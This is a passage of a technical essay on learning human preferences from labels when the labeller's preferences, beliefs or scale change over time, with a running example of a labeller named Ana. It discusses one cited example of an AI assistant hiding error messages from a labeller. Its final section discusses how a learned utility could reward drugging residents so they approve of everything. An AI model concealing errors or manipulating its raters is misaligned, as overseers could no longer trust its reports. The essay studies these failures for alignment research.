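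The essay *Normative assumptions* considers simply asking people, and points out that they sometimes lie or mislead, and that their biases make their opinions an unreliable guide to their values. Trusting their answers is therefore what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about people's values or rationality that observation alone cannot establish. It seems a reasonable assumption for Ana, who has little reason to lie about imaginary towns, but it doesn't determine whether the fall from 70 to 50 reflects a change in her utility or in how she uses the scale. Every mark could still be exactly what the town was worth to her at that moment. This account is very simple and fits her marks perfectly, but it leaves nothing constant to recover.

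Armstrong and Mindermann describe a closely related ambiguity, in which a person behaves one way normally and another way after propaganda or drugs. The person may have acquired new wants and be pursuing them rationally, or may still have the old wants but no longer act on them. Both interpretations predict the same behaviour. If Ana's choices change after she has a baby, hardly anyone would say that her old preferences are still her real ones and have been overridden, but some people might say so if her choices change after a month without sleep.

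The line between state and condition also depends partly on how the situation is described. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, asks whether a hungry person has a preference for eating that depends on hunger, or a constant preference for eating when hungry. Similarly, if the designers include "Ana has a small child" in the world state, her change of mind becomes a constant preference for quiet towns when she has a small child.

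In a discussion beneath Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), one commenter gives an example in which no amount of data could show whether people eat apples because they like them or because some irrationality makes them act as if they did. Paul Christiano replies that value learning normally starts from a causal model in which fixed preferences cause what people say, and then infers the preferences from what they say. All the assumptions are in this model, which Christiano concedes is very difficult to specify.

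### How many assumptions are enough

People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of such assumptions will be enough. Armstrong later described an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario.

In the optimistic case, people supply a few examples, such as an instance of anchoring (letting an irrelevant number affect a judgement) labelled as a bias. An algorithm uses these to form working categories of preference, belief and bias. It can then use psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels, which contain vast amounts of information about what people want. Before it has the categories, it can only treat those texts as more behaviour to predict.

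The pessimistic scenario is that the categories have no clear borders. The brain reuses its parts, and moral feelings about purity, for example, draw on disgust. *Three anchorings* describes three situations in which people price chocolates differently because of one detail. The difference is clearly a bias in one situation, clearly a preference in another, and debatable in the third. An algorithm might correctly sort the examples it was given but make large errors everywhere else. On this view, a more intelligent algorithm would not help because the task itself is poorly defined.

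Language models have since been trained on most of the texts that Armstrong had in mind, and they explain anchoring well. This only weakly supports the optimistic scenario, because the pessimistic one also allows for success on textbook cases. A harder test would be to have a model determine whether Ana's sterner marks in November come from boredom or from higher standards, when her friends might disagree.

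Other kinds of evidence could reduce the number of assumptions. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For instance, people discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences, and this difference may be evidence of a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann consider looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, a poker player with a strong hand calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win and expect him to win because he seems confident. An observer could distinguish these motives by her reasoning, but only if the observer understood what each step of it referred to. The council could similarly ask Ana to explain some of her marks, though it would have to trust her explanations.

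### When only the scale changes

If the designers are willing to assume that Ana's preferences and beliefs stay fixed and only her use of the scale changes, the separation becomes simple algebra. Suppose that in period t she marks according to

y = a_t + b_t u(x), with b_t positive

Here a_t moves all her marks up or down, and b_t spreads them out or squeezes them together. To estimate both, the designers have Ana mark the same few anchor states in each period.

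Say there are two anchors, P and Q, and marks run from 0 to 10. Early on, P gets 2 and Q gets 6. Later, P gets 5 and Q gets 7. Let the early marks serve as the utilities, so that a = 0 and b = 1 in the early period. The late marks then give two equations:

5 = a + 2b

7 = a + 6b

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 2 = 4b, so b = 0.5 and a = 4. A late mark is therefore 4 plus half the early mark, and to convert a late mark back we subtract 4 and double the result. A state that gets 8 late is worth (8 − 4) / 0.5 = 8 on the early scale, the point where the two scales agree. A state that gets 6 late is worth 4, so it belongs below a state that got 5 early, although a pooled model would tend to rank it above.

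The zero and the unit of the utilities remain arbitrary. Adding 10 to every utility, or doubling them all, would fit equally well with different values of a and b. This is harmless because neither change affects which town ranks higher or which of two risky plans has the better average outcome. The only functions h still allowed in the earlier argument are straight lines with a positive slope.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) takes a parallel result for choices from earlier work. If the labeller sees everything that matters and chooses according to the S-shaped function with a known steepness, the frequency of each choice determines the difference in utility between the two options, and these differences together determine the utilities up to an added constant. A shift in a_t does not affect choices. A shift in b_t would make the labeller look more or less decisive,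 which an anchor pair could measure.

Real marks contain errors, so two anchors are too few. Suppose Ana's hand slips and she gives Q a late mark of 8, one point too high. The same calculation then gives b = 0.75 and a = 3.5, and a state that gets 8 late is worth 6 instead of 8. Placing the anchors far apart on the scale reduces this problem, as does marking each one several times. Ana should also not recognise the anchors, because if she remembers and repeats her old marks for them, those marks will not change even though her other marks have.

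A third anchor can test the assumption, because two points always lie on some line but a third may not lie on it. If anchor R got 4 early, it should get about 6 late. If it gets 9, either Ana made a mistake, her scale changed nonlinearly, or something other than the scale changed. If the change is nonlinear but keeps the order of the states, the designers can use many anchors to trace the curve and convert late marks into early ones. But they can no longer be sure that equal steps on the early scale were ever equal steps in utility, so the marks establish only the order.

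The method fails visibly when two anchors swap order. If P rises from 2 to 7 while Q falls from 6 to 5, the calculation gives b = −0.5, which the assumption forbids. Barring mistakes, Ana's preferences or beliefs about at least one of the two must have changed, but it is impossible to tell from the marks whether she thinks better of P or worse of Q. If a dozen other anchors stayed consistent with one another, it would be reasonable to attribute the change to P and Q, but this relies on a further assumption that most anchors keep their value.

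The correction can also fail without any visible sign. Suppose the anchors are towns that differ only in how noisy they are. Ana comes to care half as much about noise and uses the scale so that P, R and Q now get 5, 6 and 7. A change of scale would have produced the same marks, so the third anchor does not reveal the problem. The correction then doubles every late difference, even those unrelated to noise. Two towns that get 6 and 7 late because one has a better park come out as 4 and 6, so the better park appears to be worth twice what it is worth to Ana. Anchors that also differed in their parks would have exposed the mistake. If the value of every town had really changed by the same linear rule, no choice of anchors would help, but the correction would at least preserve the late ranking.

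When the labels are choices between states, another possible assumption is that the labeller's preferences vary symmetrically around an average. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that a suitable method then recovers the order of the states by average utility, which the usual method can get wrong. This works roughly because the average and median of a symmetric distribution coincide, so the state chosen in more than half the comparisons between two states also has the higher average utility. If utility is a weighted sum of features, the estimator recovers the relative sizes of the average weights but not their overall scale. Ben's preferences about night buses break this assumption, because he wants the buses far more strongly when he works nights than he objects to them when he works days.

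### Overlap and hidden causes

Anchors work because the labeller marks the same states in both periods. Suppose instead that Ana marks only quiet towns in the spring, giving them an average of 60, and only busy towns in the autumn, giving them an average of 40. She may prefer quiet towns by 20 points and never have changed, or she may like both equally and have begun marking 20 points lower. The data fit both explanations equally well, and recording the dates doesn't help because the date and the type of town always change together.

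Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the matter as a problem in causal inference, much like a medical trial. The pair of texts that a labeller sees is the treatment, and the choice is the outcome. Each labeller has a choice that they would make for every possible pair, but the designers see it only for the pairs that they actually show. Three assumptions are enough to fill in the rest on average:

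- **Consistency.** The recorded choice is the one that the labeller would make when shown that pair.
- **No hidden cause.** Nothing unrecorded affects both what a labeller sees and how they respond.
- **Overlap.** Every labeller, whatever their recorded characteristics, has some chance of seeing every combination of texts.

For Ana, a hidden cause might be a friend's new job on the railways, which makes her keener on trams and also leads her to ask the council for more descriptions of towns with trams. Those towns would then get high marks partly because she read about them when she was keenest on trams. This is Siththaranjan and colleagues' hidden context, with the added problem that it also affects which descriptions she labels. If the council shuffles the descriptions and Ana reads them in the order she receives them, her condition cannot affect what she reads.

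Nobody can show a labeller every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar relax the overlap requirement. They assume that a limited set of underlying features determines the labeller's judgement, and require overlap only in combinations of those features. Ana need not read about every town in both seasons if she reads about quiet, busy, green and tram-lined ones in both. This becomes difficult when features occur together. If every tram town in the set is also noisy, a fall in Ana's marks for them could mean that she likes trams less or that she likes noise less.

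They used simulated preferences to measure how much this matters. The true reward for a chatbot's answer was one quarter its truthfulness and three quarters how well it followed instructions. They varied the correlation between the two in the training data. At a correlation of 0.6, the trained model picked the better answer in 67.8 per cent of new cases like those it was trained on, but in 59.7 per cent of cases where the correlation was negative. At a training correlation of 0.9, its accuracy on the negative-correlation cases fell to 57.8 per cent. The correlation in the full dataset they drew on is 0.63.

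In an experiment closer to the case of a changing labeller, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar reused Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness judgments but told each model which standard applied. When each standard appeared in the training data only with its own kind of prompt, all three models scored just under 55 per cent on prompts of the other kind, barely better than guessing. Two of the models were designed to separate a text's content from the labeller's aim. They did better than the plain model when the training data included some prompts paired with the other standard, but not when it included none.

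Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and that in real projects the model is not given the labeller's aim. They recommend assigning texts at random. For Ana, this would make g(x, c) trustworthy, so the council could tell how her marks for trams changed between March and November, but not whether the change was in her preferences or in her scale.

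### When the labeller sees only part of the state

The description of the tram town left out the swimming baths, so Ana's marks depended on what she believed about them. If the designers know those beliefs, they can allow for them. Let v₁ be the value of the town with both the tram and the baths, and v₂ its value with the tram alone. Ana put the chance of closure at 5 per cent in March and 55 per cent in November, so her marks of 70 and 50 give

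0.95 v₁ + 0.05 v₂ = 70

0.45 v₁ + 0.55 v₂ = 50

The March equation alone has many solutions, including 72 and 32, 73 and 13, and 70 and 70, the last of which would mean that Ana doesn't care about the baths. Only 72 and 32 satisfy both equations. Her change of belief would mislead a pooled model, but here it supplies the missing information. Laidlaw and Russell's *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) makes a related argument about yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty.

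Lang and colleagues give the general result for choices. They assume that the labeller assigns a probability to each thing that might have happened, given what the labeller can see, and chooses according to expected value. If the designers know these probabilities exactly, unlimited choices determine the utilities up to an added constant and what Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity, which is the set of all adjustments to the utilities that leave all the labeller's expected values unchanged. If the designers have only the March mark, one such adjustment is to raise v₁ by 1 and lower v₂ by 19.

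In one example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant installs software and can hide its error messages. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors, so the labeller's choices don't reveal how much worse the concealment is. In another example, the assistant can produce a long log that the labeller would rather not read, and the labeller's choices determine the utilities. Lang and colleagues ran four simulations based on these examples. The standard method, which assumes that the labeller sees everything, never learned the best behaviour. A method given the labeller's true beliefs learned it in three of the simulations, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained.

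In practice, the designers will know the labeller's beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the utilities. If the council thought Ana's November figure was 45 per cent instead of 55, it would infer utilities of 72.5 and 22.5, which is wrong about the town without baths but not absurd. The inferred utilities are much more sensitive to errors when beliefs hardly vary. If Ana's estimate had risen only from 5 to 10 per cent, a one-point error in the second mark would change v₂ by 19.

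People can't realistically hold a probability for every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people think in terms of features. They model a rating as the sum of the strengths of the features a person believes are present, each multiplied by how much the person likes that feature. In their example, a child rates four stories, and the table gives the strength of each feature as the child perceives it.

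| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Only one set of weights produces these ratings: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear telling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. With those weights, the designers can score any other story whose features they know. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the designers can build the features of every possible state by adding and subtracting multiples of the features the labeller perceived in the examples. Prior knowledge can make up for a missing example. Without story C, the designers could not work out the weight on scariness from the ratings unless they already knew, for example, that children dislike moral lessons exactly as much as they like being scared.

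In Lang and Forré's example of failure, a programmer reviews code and never notices a security flaw. Flaws then have no effect on the ratings, so a learned utility function that rewards them fits the ratings as well as one that punishes them. If the programmer notices the flaw in just one more piece of code, the ambiguity disappears, even though they still misjudge the earlier piece. But the designers must know which flaws the programmer noticed.

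Lang and Forré prove that a more flexible model of the labeller's beliefs can replace an exact one if it can represent every combination of utilities and ratings that the exact one allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. The two conditions are hard to meet together, because a more flexible model tends to leave more ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest building such a belief model from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tried it.

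A designer would also have to model beliefs about the system, such as those that Dandekar and colleagues studied. All these results also assume that the labeller's preferences are fixed. If Ana's preferences about trams had changed during the months when she read the council's accounts, there would be four unknown values and still only two equations.

### Which assumptions the data can test

Designers can combine these assumptions, and the methods for estimating utilities each rely on some of them.

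| Assumption | What it helps to recover | Can data test it? |
|---|---|---|
| The labeller judges similar states in every recorded condition | The label for each state in each condition, but no single utility function | Yes, for features that the designers record |
| No hidden cause links the labeller's condition to the choice of states | The effect of the condition on labels, free of the effect of selection | Not from labels alone; random assignment makes it true |
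| Better states get higher labels | The order of states within a condition | No; it rests on trusting the labeller |
| Only the scale changes, and it keeps the order of states | One order for all periods | Partly; anchors that swap places count against it |
| Only the scale changes, and it does so along a straight line | Utilities, apart from their zero and unit | Partly, with three or more anchors |
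| The anchors keep their true value | The size of the scale change | Only if some anchors move out of line with the others |
| Preferences vary symmetrically around an average | The order of states by average utility | Hardly, from choices alone |
| The designers know the labeller's beliefs, which vary enough, and preferences stay fixed | The value of things the labeller could not see | Partly; designers can check the variety and ask about the beliefs |

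## Methods for estimating utilities while the labeller changes

Designers can handle a labeller who changes in four main ways: give recent labels more weight, infer the labeller's condition from the labels, correct the ratings using items that the labeller rates repeatedly, or change how they collect labels. Researchers developed most of these methods for other problems, such as differences between users or between examiners, so they need some adapting before the council can apply them to Ana.

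### Giving recent labels more weight

If the council wants to serve Ana as she is now, her old labels are worth less than her new ones. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, build this idea into direct preference optimisation, a common way of tuning a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. The tuned model's probabilities imply a utility for each answer:

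utility of an answer = τ × log(probability under the tuned model / probability under the original model)

Here τ is a constant, and a further term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Ordinary training pushes the utility of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one, whatever the date of the choice. The version by Son and colleagues needs a date for every choice and minimises

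loss = Σ −γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(d)

where d is the utility of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, t is when the person chose, T is the present and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The latest choices have a weight of 1. With γ at 0.95, choices made 50 steps earlier have a weight of about 0.08. As γ approaches 1, the method turns back into a pooled model.

The same weighting works for marks. With a discount factor of 0.8 a month, Ana's March mark of 70 for the tram town counts about 0.17 times as much as her November mark of 50, so the weighted average is 53 instead of 60. That is close to her latest view, but it would be 53 whether she had come to value quiet, read the council's accounts or started marking more harshly. The method can't distinguish these causes because it weights labels only by age. It also can't update the estimates for towns that she marked only in the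 spring, because they have no newer marks.

Son and colleagues tested the method on simulated changes. In one experiment, one reward model labelled pairs of answers from the public dataset UltraFeedback before a switch date, and a second model labelled them after it. The task was to predict the second model's choices. When the switch came late and the two models disagreed about nearly every pair, discounting improved accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. When they disagreed on 70 per cent of pairs or fewer, discounting made little difference. In another experiment, the labels moved gradually from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Discounting gave accuracies above 60 per cent, against about 55 per cent for the ordinary methods. Adding the date to the prompt did not help meaningfully.

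The difficulty is choosing γ. The theoretical analysis sets it using an upper limit on total preference drift, which the designers must know beforehand. In a third experiment, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a real project wouldn't know. Drift also makes labels less informative. The guaranteed error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, rather than the square root as in standard results for fixed preferences, so halving it takes sixteen times as many labels instead of four.

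Discounting old labels too heavily is also a mistake. *LATTE* (2026), which forecasts people's tastes from their reviews, proves that a plain average can be more accurate than the latest observation if drift is small compared with noise. Suppose Ana marks one town every month for nine months, with chance errors of about 5 points. If its value to her falls by 2.5 points a month, the average is 10 points out of date and the latest mark is much more accurate. If it falls by half a point a month, the average is only 2 points out of date, and its typical error is about half that of the latest mark. Fitting a straight line through the marks would remove the lag if the drift were steady, but *PEARL* (2026) argues that preferences usually change quickly and then settle.

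### Inferring the labeller's condition

To recover Ana's March view as well as her November one, a model has to represent her condition. Variational preference learning does this with a hidden variable, z, a short list of numbers that the model infers from a person's answers. Poddar, Wan and colleagues designed the method for users who disagree with one another (*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, 2024). The only information it requires about users is which comparisons came from the same person.

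The method uses two neural networks. An encoder reads a few of one person's answered comparisons and produces a bell curve of likely values for z. A decoder takes a state x and a value of z drawn from that curve, and produces a utility r(x, z). Training adjusts both networks to maximise

average log-probability of the person's choices − β × (distance of the person's bell curve from a standard one)

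The first part favours values of z that help to predict the choices. The second part penalises the encoder for storing more about each person than it needs, and β sets the strength of this penalty. After a new user answers a few questions, the encoder estimates z, and the decoder can then score any state for that user. The council could treat each month of Ana's labels as coming from a different user.

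Poddar and colleagues tested this method on UltraFeedback with two kinds of simulated user. One always preferred the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. They removed the pairs on which the users agreed. With the small language model GPT-2, the method predicted 74.8 per cent of choices correctly, while an ordinary reward model and distributional preference learning each predicted about 50 per cent. With four kinds of user, the method predicted 61.5 per cent correctly, compared with 53.5 per cent for the ordinary model. In simulated robot tasks, picking the most informative questions halved the number that a new user had to answer.

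Kim and Kim (2026) later found, in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the encoder often gave every user the same value of the hidden variable z. The decoder can predict fairly well from the text alone, and the penalty is smallest when z contains no information, so training can revert to a pooled model. With four kinds of user, this happened at every value of β they tried. At the setting they used for their main comparison, the smaller of their two language models scored 57.0 per cent with the hidden variable and 57.1 per cent without it.

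Their remedy is to pair each user with an invented one who makes the opposite choices. The encoder must then give the two users opposite average values of z with the same spread, which it cannot do if it ignores the choices. This raised accuracy to 61.6 per cent. With two kinds of user, the original method did not collapse at the same setting, but it scored 62.4 per cent against 62.3 for the ordinary model, so z can vary between users and still barely improve accuracy. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports a cruder failure, in which the encoder produced invalid numbers and training broke down in two simulated robot environments.

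One person's months probably differ less than these simulated users did, which would make collapse more likely for Ana. Her condition could also change in the middle of a month. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests models on this kind of change. A simulated user's preferences change after life events, and the model must infer the current ones from past conversations. If it keeps using an old preference, it ranks answers by a utility function that the user no longer has.

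Even a perfect fit would give the council only r(x, March) and r(x, November). This is the function g again, with an estimated condition in place of a recorded one. The difference between the two values of z could reflect the baby, the baths or a stricter use of the scale. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) writes each prediction as a shared base plus an adjustment that depends on z. The base is the prediction for a z of zero, roughly the middle of whatever mixture of people or months the data contained, rather than the stable part that the council wants.

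Utilities learned from comparisons also have no common scale, so the numbers for March might be ten times as large as those for November. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each utility with the state's average probability of beating the other states under the same z. This is a Borda count for each condition. It runs from 0 to 1 in both months but, like any Borda count, understates strong preferences.

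*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds absolute judgments to the comparisons. Its model gives each answer a mean utility and a spread. Comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of these values, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves the predictions unchanged. How often an answer's utility exceeds each of two thresholds is enough to determine both its mean and its spread. If a town exceeds 40 in 84 per cent of judgments and 60 in 16 per cent, its mean is 50 and its spread is 10. For Ana, this would work only if a judgment of "better than 60" meant the same thing in November as in March.

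### Correcting ratings with repeated or shared items

Survey researchers face a similar problem when one person describes their eyesight as "good" and another with the same eyesight describes it as "fair". King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed asking respondents to rate hypothetical people as well as themselves. Everyone reads the same short descriptions of these people, known as anchoring vignettes, so differences in how respondents rate them should reflect differences in how they use the scale.

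*Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* describes a simple correction that compares a person's self-rating with their ratings of three vignettes, converting a 5-point answer into a position on a 7-point scale. An answer below all three vignettes becomes 1, a tie with the lowest becomes 2, an answer between the lowest and the middle one becomes 3, and so on. Suppose Ana marks three anchor towns 20, 50 and 80 in March and 10, 35 and 60 in November. She marks the tram town 70 in March and 50 in November, which is between the upper two anchors each time, so its position stays at 5. The algebra of anchors would give a finer estimate, but only by assuming that her scale changed linearly. The positions become ambiguous if she gives two anchors the same mark or puts them in the wrong order.

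The method assumes that people apply the scale to the vignettes as they apply it to themselves, and that they all understand each vignette in the same way. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested both assumptions on ratings of mobility and cognition by people aged 50 and over in eight countries in Africa and Asia. For the first, the investigators used objective measures of people's abilities to work out how they applied the scale to themselves, and compared this with how they applied it to the vignettes. For the second, they used a statistical model to check whether respondents saw each vignette as describing the same level of ability. Neither assumption held between countries. The second held within some countries but not others.

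The assumption that Ana uses the scale consistently is fairly safe, since the anchors and the other items are all descriptions of towns. The other assumption is a bigger problem. A health vignette can state how far someone can walk, and that distance is the same for every reader, but no such fact determines how good an anchor town is by Ana's standards. A change in her preferences can therefore still be mistaken for a change in her scale, as it was with the anchors that differed only in noise.

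Researchers have also tried vignettes on the same patients over time. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* reports one of the first such attempts, which went well in pretests, though the investigators came to doubt that the approach was reliable. Adding detail to a vignette helped patients understand it in the same way, but could also make the person in it less like them. Patients who could not identify with that person might then use the scale differently for the vignette and for themselves.

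Examination boards use a statistical model of the rater. In the version given by *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), the chance of an examiner awarding category k rather than the one below it follows

log-odds = ability − difficulty − severity − threshold for k

where each examiner has their own severity, which can drift. To adapt this to Ana, the council would replace ability with the merit of the town, drop the difficulty term, and treat Ana in each month as a separate examiner. Towns that she marks in several months link the months together. The council could also estimate every town's merit from the March marks, hold those merits fixed and estimate only her severity in November. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a similar procedure to place language models on a scale of hatefulness calibrated by human raters, and finds that all of them flagged comments more readily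 than the median human did.

A single severity for each month may be too simple. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) found that reviewers differed in severity when they judged matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly at all when they recorded whether a video had frozen, so applying one correction to everything would have been wrong. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that an examiner may also be harsher with some candidates than with others. Modellers can let severity vary from item to item, but the more freely it varies, the closer the model comes to the unrestricted s(x, c), which can be made to fit any utility function.

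Comparing Ana with other raters would help only if those raters didn't change too. *LATTE* subtracts the responses of other people who reviewed the same item, leaving only how the user differs from them. If all the residents turned against trams together, that difference would stay the same. *Reliability of AI Agents* similarly acknowledges that if both its reviewers had become stricter, the AI agent they were reviewing would have appeared to get worse.

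The problem is easier with an automatic judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) keeps a fixed set of items with human labels collected before monitoring starts. Since the items and labels stay the same, any change in the judge's scores on them must come from the judge. But there is no standard for Ana's preferences other than Ana herself. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* makes the same point about patients who rate their own health.

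Some health researchers therefore ask patients to look back and rate their earlier health again, as the radiotherapy patient did when he decided that his pain of 8 should have been a 6. The two-point gap estimates how much his scale changed, if he remembers the pain correctly. Sawatzky and colleagues describe studies that instead ask patients to rate the importance of each area of life on several occasions. The council could similarly ask Ana how much quiet matters to her. A third approach, described in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, is to predict each patient's score at three or more times and look for a pattern in the prediction errors. This can detect that something has shifted, but the pattern could have several causes. In 10 of the 14 qualitative studies reviewed in *Response shifting*, the researchers noted other possible explanations for their findings.

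Drift can be hard to measure with repeated items, as a small annotation project shows. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked instances of a rhetorical habit in research papers as annoying or not, and each unknowingly judged 80 of them twice. The first annotator gave the same label both times in 61 cases, and the second in 67. The second annotator labelled two batches on different days and found 5.6 per cent of recent examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0 per cent in the second. Among that annotator's repeats, only two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed from it, too few to rule out chance. A rise of that size would, on average, affect only three or four items in 80. Because the examples appeared in random order, any drift should have affected all groups of papers alike and had little effect on comparisons between them.

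### Changing how people answer

Designers can also try to make people answer the way the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a delivery game in which a van loses a point for most moves, gains one for a coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned the scoring, then compared pairs of short routes. They might prefer the route with more points so far or the one that shows better play, and these can conflict, for example if one route collects coins but leads away from the destination. Learning algorithms usually assume that people go by the points so far.

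The experimenters tried three interventions: showing people the relevant figure for each path, teaching them to calculate it, or changing only the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for the points rule and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for the good-play rule. They also tested whether the teaching carried over to a new game with a spaceship. The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule, with and without the intervention.

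| Intervention | Participants per group | Points so far | Good play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teaching the rule | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teaching it, then changing the game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the figure had a large effect, but designers can do this only if they already know the utilities, so the result shows only that people can be influenced. Teaching worked for both rules in the original game. The new wording had a clear effect only for the points rule. The groups were small, and the experimenters excluded 33 of the 60 people in the wording experiment, mostly for failing checks of understanding or attention.

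Better agreement with a rule did not always produce better utilities. In the original game, utility functions estimated from the choices of people who had learned the points rule led to worse driving than those estimated from the untaught group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the points rule, which can leave the utilities undetermined even when people follow it. Teaching can also tire labellers, which is itself a change in their condition. In the spaceship game, people who had learned the good-play rule found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned the points rule.

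An obvious objection is that this steers the labeller. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they aim to change how people express their values, not the values themselves. But the values in the experiment came from the rules of a game, so it couldn't show whether teaching would change a person's own values. People seem to have followed the points rule without believing in it. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), average agreement was 4.2 among those who had learned the points rule in the original game and 6.3 among those who had learned the good-play rule.

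For Ana, a mild version seems harmless and useful. The council could tell her that 50 always means "as good as the town today" and show her the same facts about the baths every month. That should reduce changes in her scale and beliefs without telling her what to want. Teaching her to mark towns by average journey time would keep her labels even steadier, but she would be applying the council's rule instead of her own preferences, so her labels wouldn't show whether those preferences changed after the baby arrived. None of these experiments followed anyone for months, so they don't show how long the effect of an instruction lasts.

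### What each method returns

For the tram town, discounting gives a figure near 53. A hidden-variable model, if it works, gives 70 for March and 50 for November. With shared items, the tram town's corrected value hardly changes between the two months if the anchors fell by about as much as it did. If the anchors didn't move, the 20-point fall remains, and the council still has to find out whether it came from a new preference or from news about the baths. Changing how Ana answers doesn't produce an estimate, but it can make the other methods' assumptions more accurate. The council could also combine methods, for example by fitting a separate view for each month and using anchors to put those views on one scale.

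| Method | What it needs besides the labels | What it returns | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting recent labels | Dates and a discount factor | One utility function, close to the latest view | It follows any recent change, including a bad week |
| Inferring a hidden variable | Which labels share a condition | One view per condition | The variable collapses, or mixes preferences with beliefs and scale |
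| Correcting with repeated or shared items | Anchors that the labeller rates in every period | All views on a common scale | The labeller's real opinion of the anchors changes |
| Changing how people answer | Control over instructions and questions | Labels closer to the assumed rule, for another method to use | People report the rule and not their own view |

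## Whether the separation holds for states outside the training set

Suppose the council's correction has worked. The council gave Ana anchor towns every month, put all her marks on one scale, and now has a utility function that fits the 2,000 descriptions almost perfectly. The planning system will use this function to score millions of towns that Ana never read about. Her marks don't determine those scores, because two functions can agree on every town in the training set and differ widely on a town outside it. This would be true even if the designers had correctly separated the effect of the town from the effect of her condition in every mark.

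### When the labeller lives in the state

A person who labels pictures of cats does not appear in the pictures, but Ana lives in the town. Nearly any full account of the town in ten years' time includes an older Ana who has opinions about it. A model could therefore learn either of two rules from her marks:

V(x) = how good town x is by the standards Ana holds while labelling

L(x) = the mark that the Ana who lives in town x would give it

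Assume that her standards stay the same in any ordinary town. On a scale from 0 to 10, the rules might then give these values:

| Town | V | L |
|---|---|---|
| Tram, park and swimming baths | 8 | 8 |
| Tram and park, no baths | 6 | 6 |
| Heavy traffic, no park | 3 | 3 |
| Heavy traffic, no park, and a drug in the water makes Ana approve of everything | 1 | 10 |

If the training set contains only the first three towns, both rules fit it perfectly. But a system that maximises V builds the town with the baths, while one that maximises L builds the town with the drug. A model with no training error can therefore give the drugged town the top score. Whether a system would set out to change Ana is a separate question.

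The most useful extra labels come in pairs that change the resident but not the town. In the last two rows, which are one such pair, V falls from 3 to 1 while L rises from 3 to 10. Another pair could compare the town with the baths as it is and with a future Ana who has come to disapprove of everything. V might be 7 for the second version, while L would be 0. Without a pair like this second one, a model could fit the labels by learning that a resident's enthusiasm predicts a low V. The council could also describe a town that Ana has left, where L is undefined but V still has a value.

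Ana has to judge these towns from outside, as the person she is when she reads about them. If the council could ask the drugged Ana, she would answer 10, as L predicts. Every label given from inside a town is a value of L by definition, so collecting more of them could never provide evidence against L. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) also recommend keeping the person who evaluates a possible future separate from the people living in it, so that making those people easy to please cannot raise its score. They acknowledge that the evaluator may not share the preferences of anyone who lives there. For example, if an older Ana had come to love traffic for good reasons, her town would still be scored 3.

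Labels from outside can exclude L, but no finite number of them excludes every rival. If Ana marks fifty towns with drugged residents, a model could learn "the mark the resident would give, unless drugged" and go wrong on a town where relentless advertising has had the same effect. More generally, take any town x* that she has not marked, and let R be a rule that equals V everywhere except that R(x*) = 10. R fits all her marks, and however many she adds, there is always another unmarked town to serve as x*. Every learning algorithm favours some rules over others that fit equally well, a tendency called its inductive bias, so it would be unlikely to arrive at a rule as contrived as R. L is more worrying because it is simple, and an algorithm might well favour it.

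### What the marks are about

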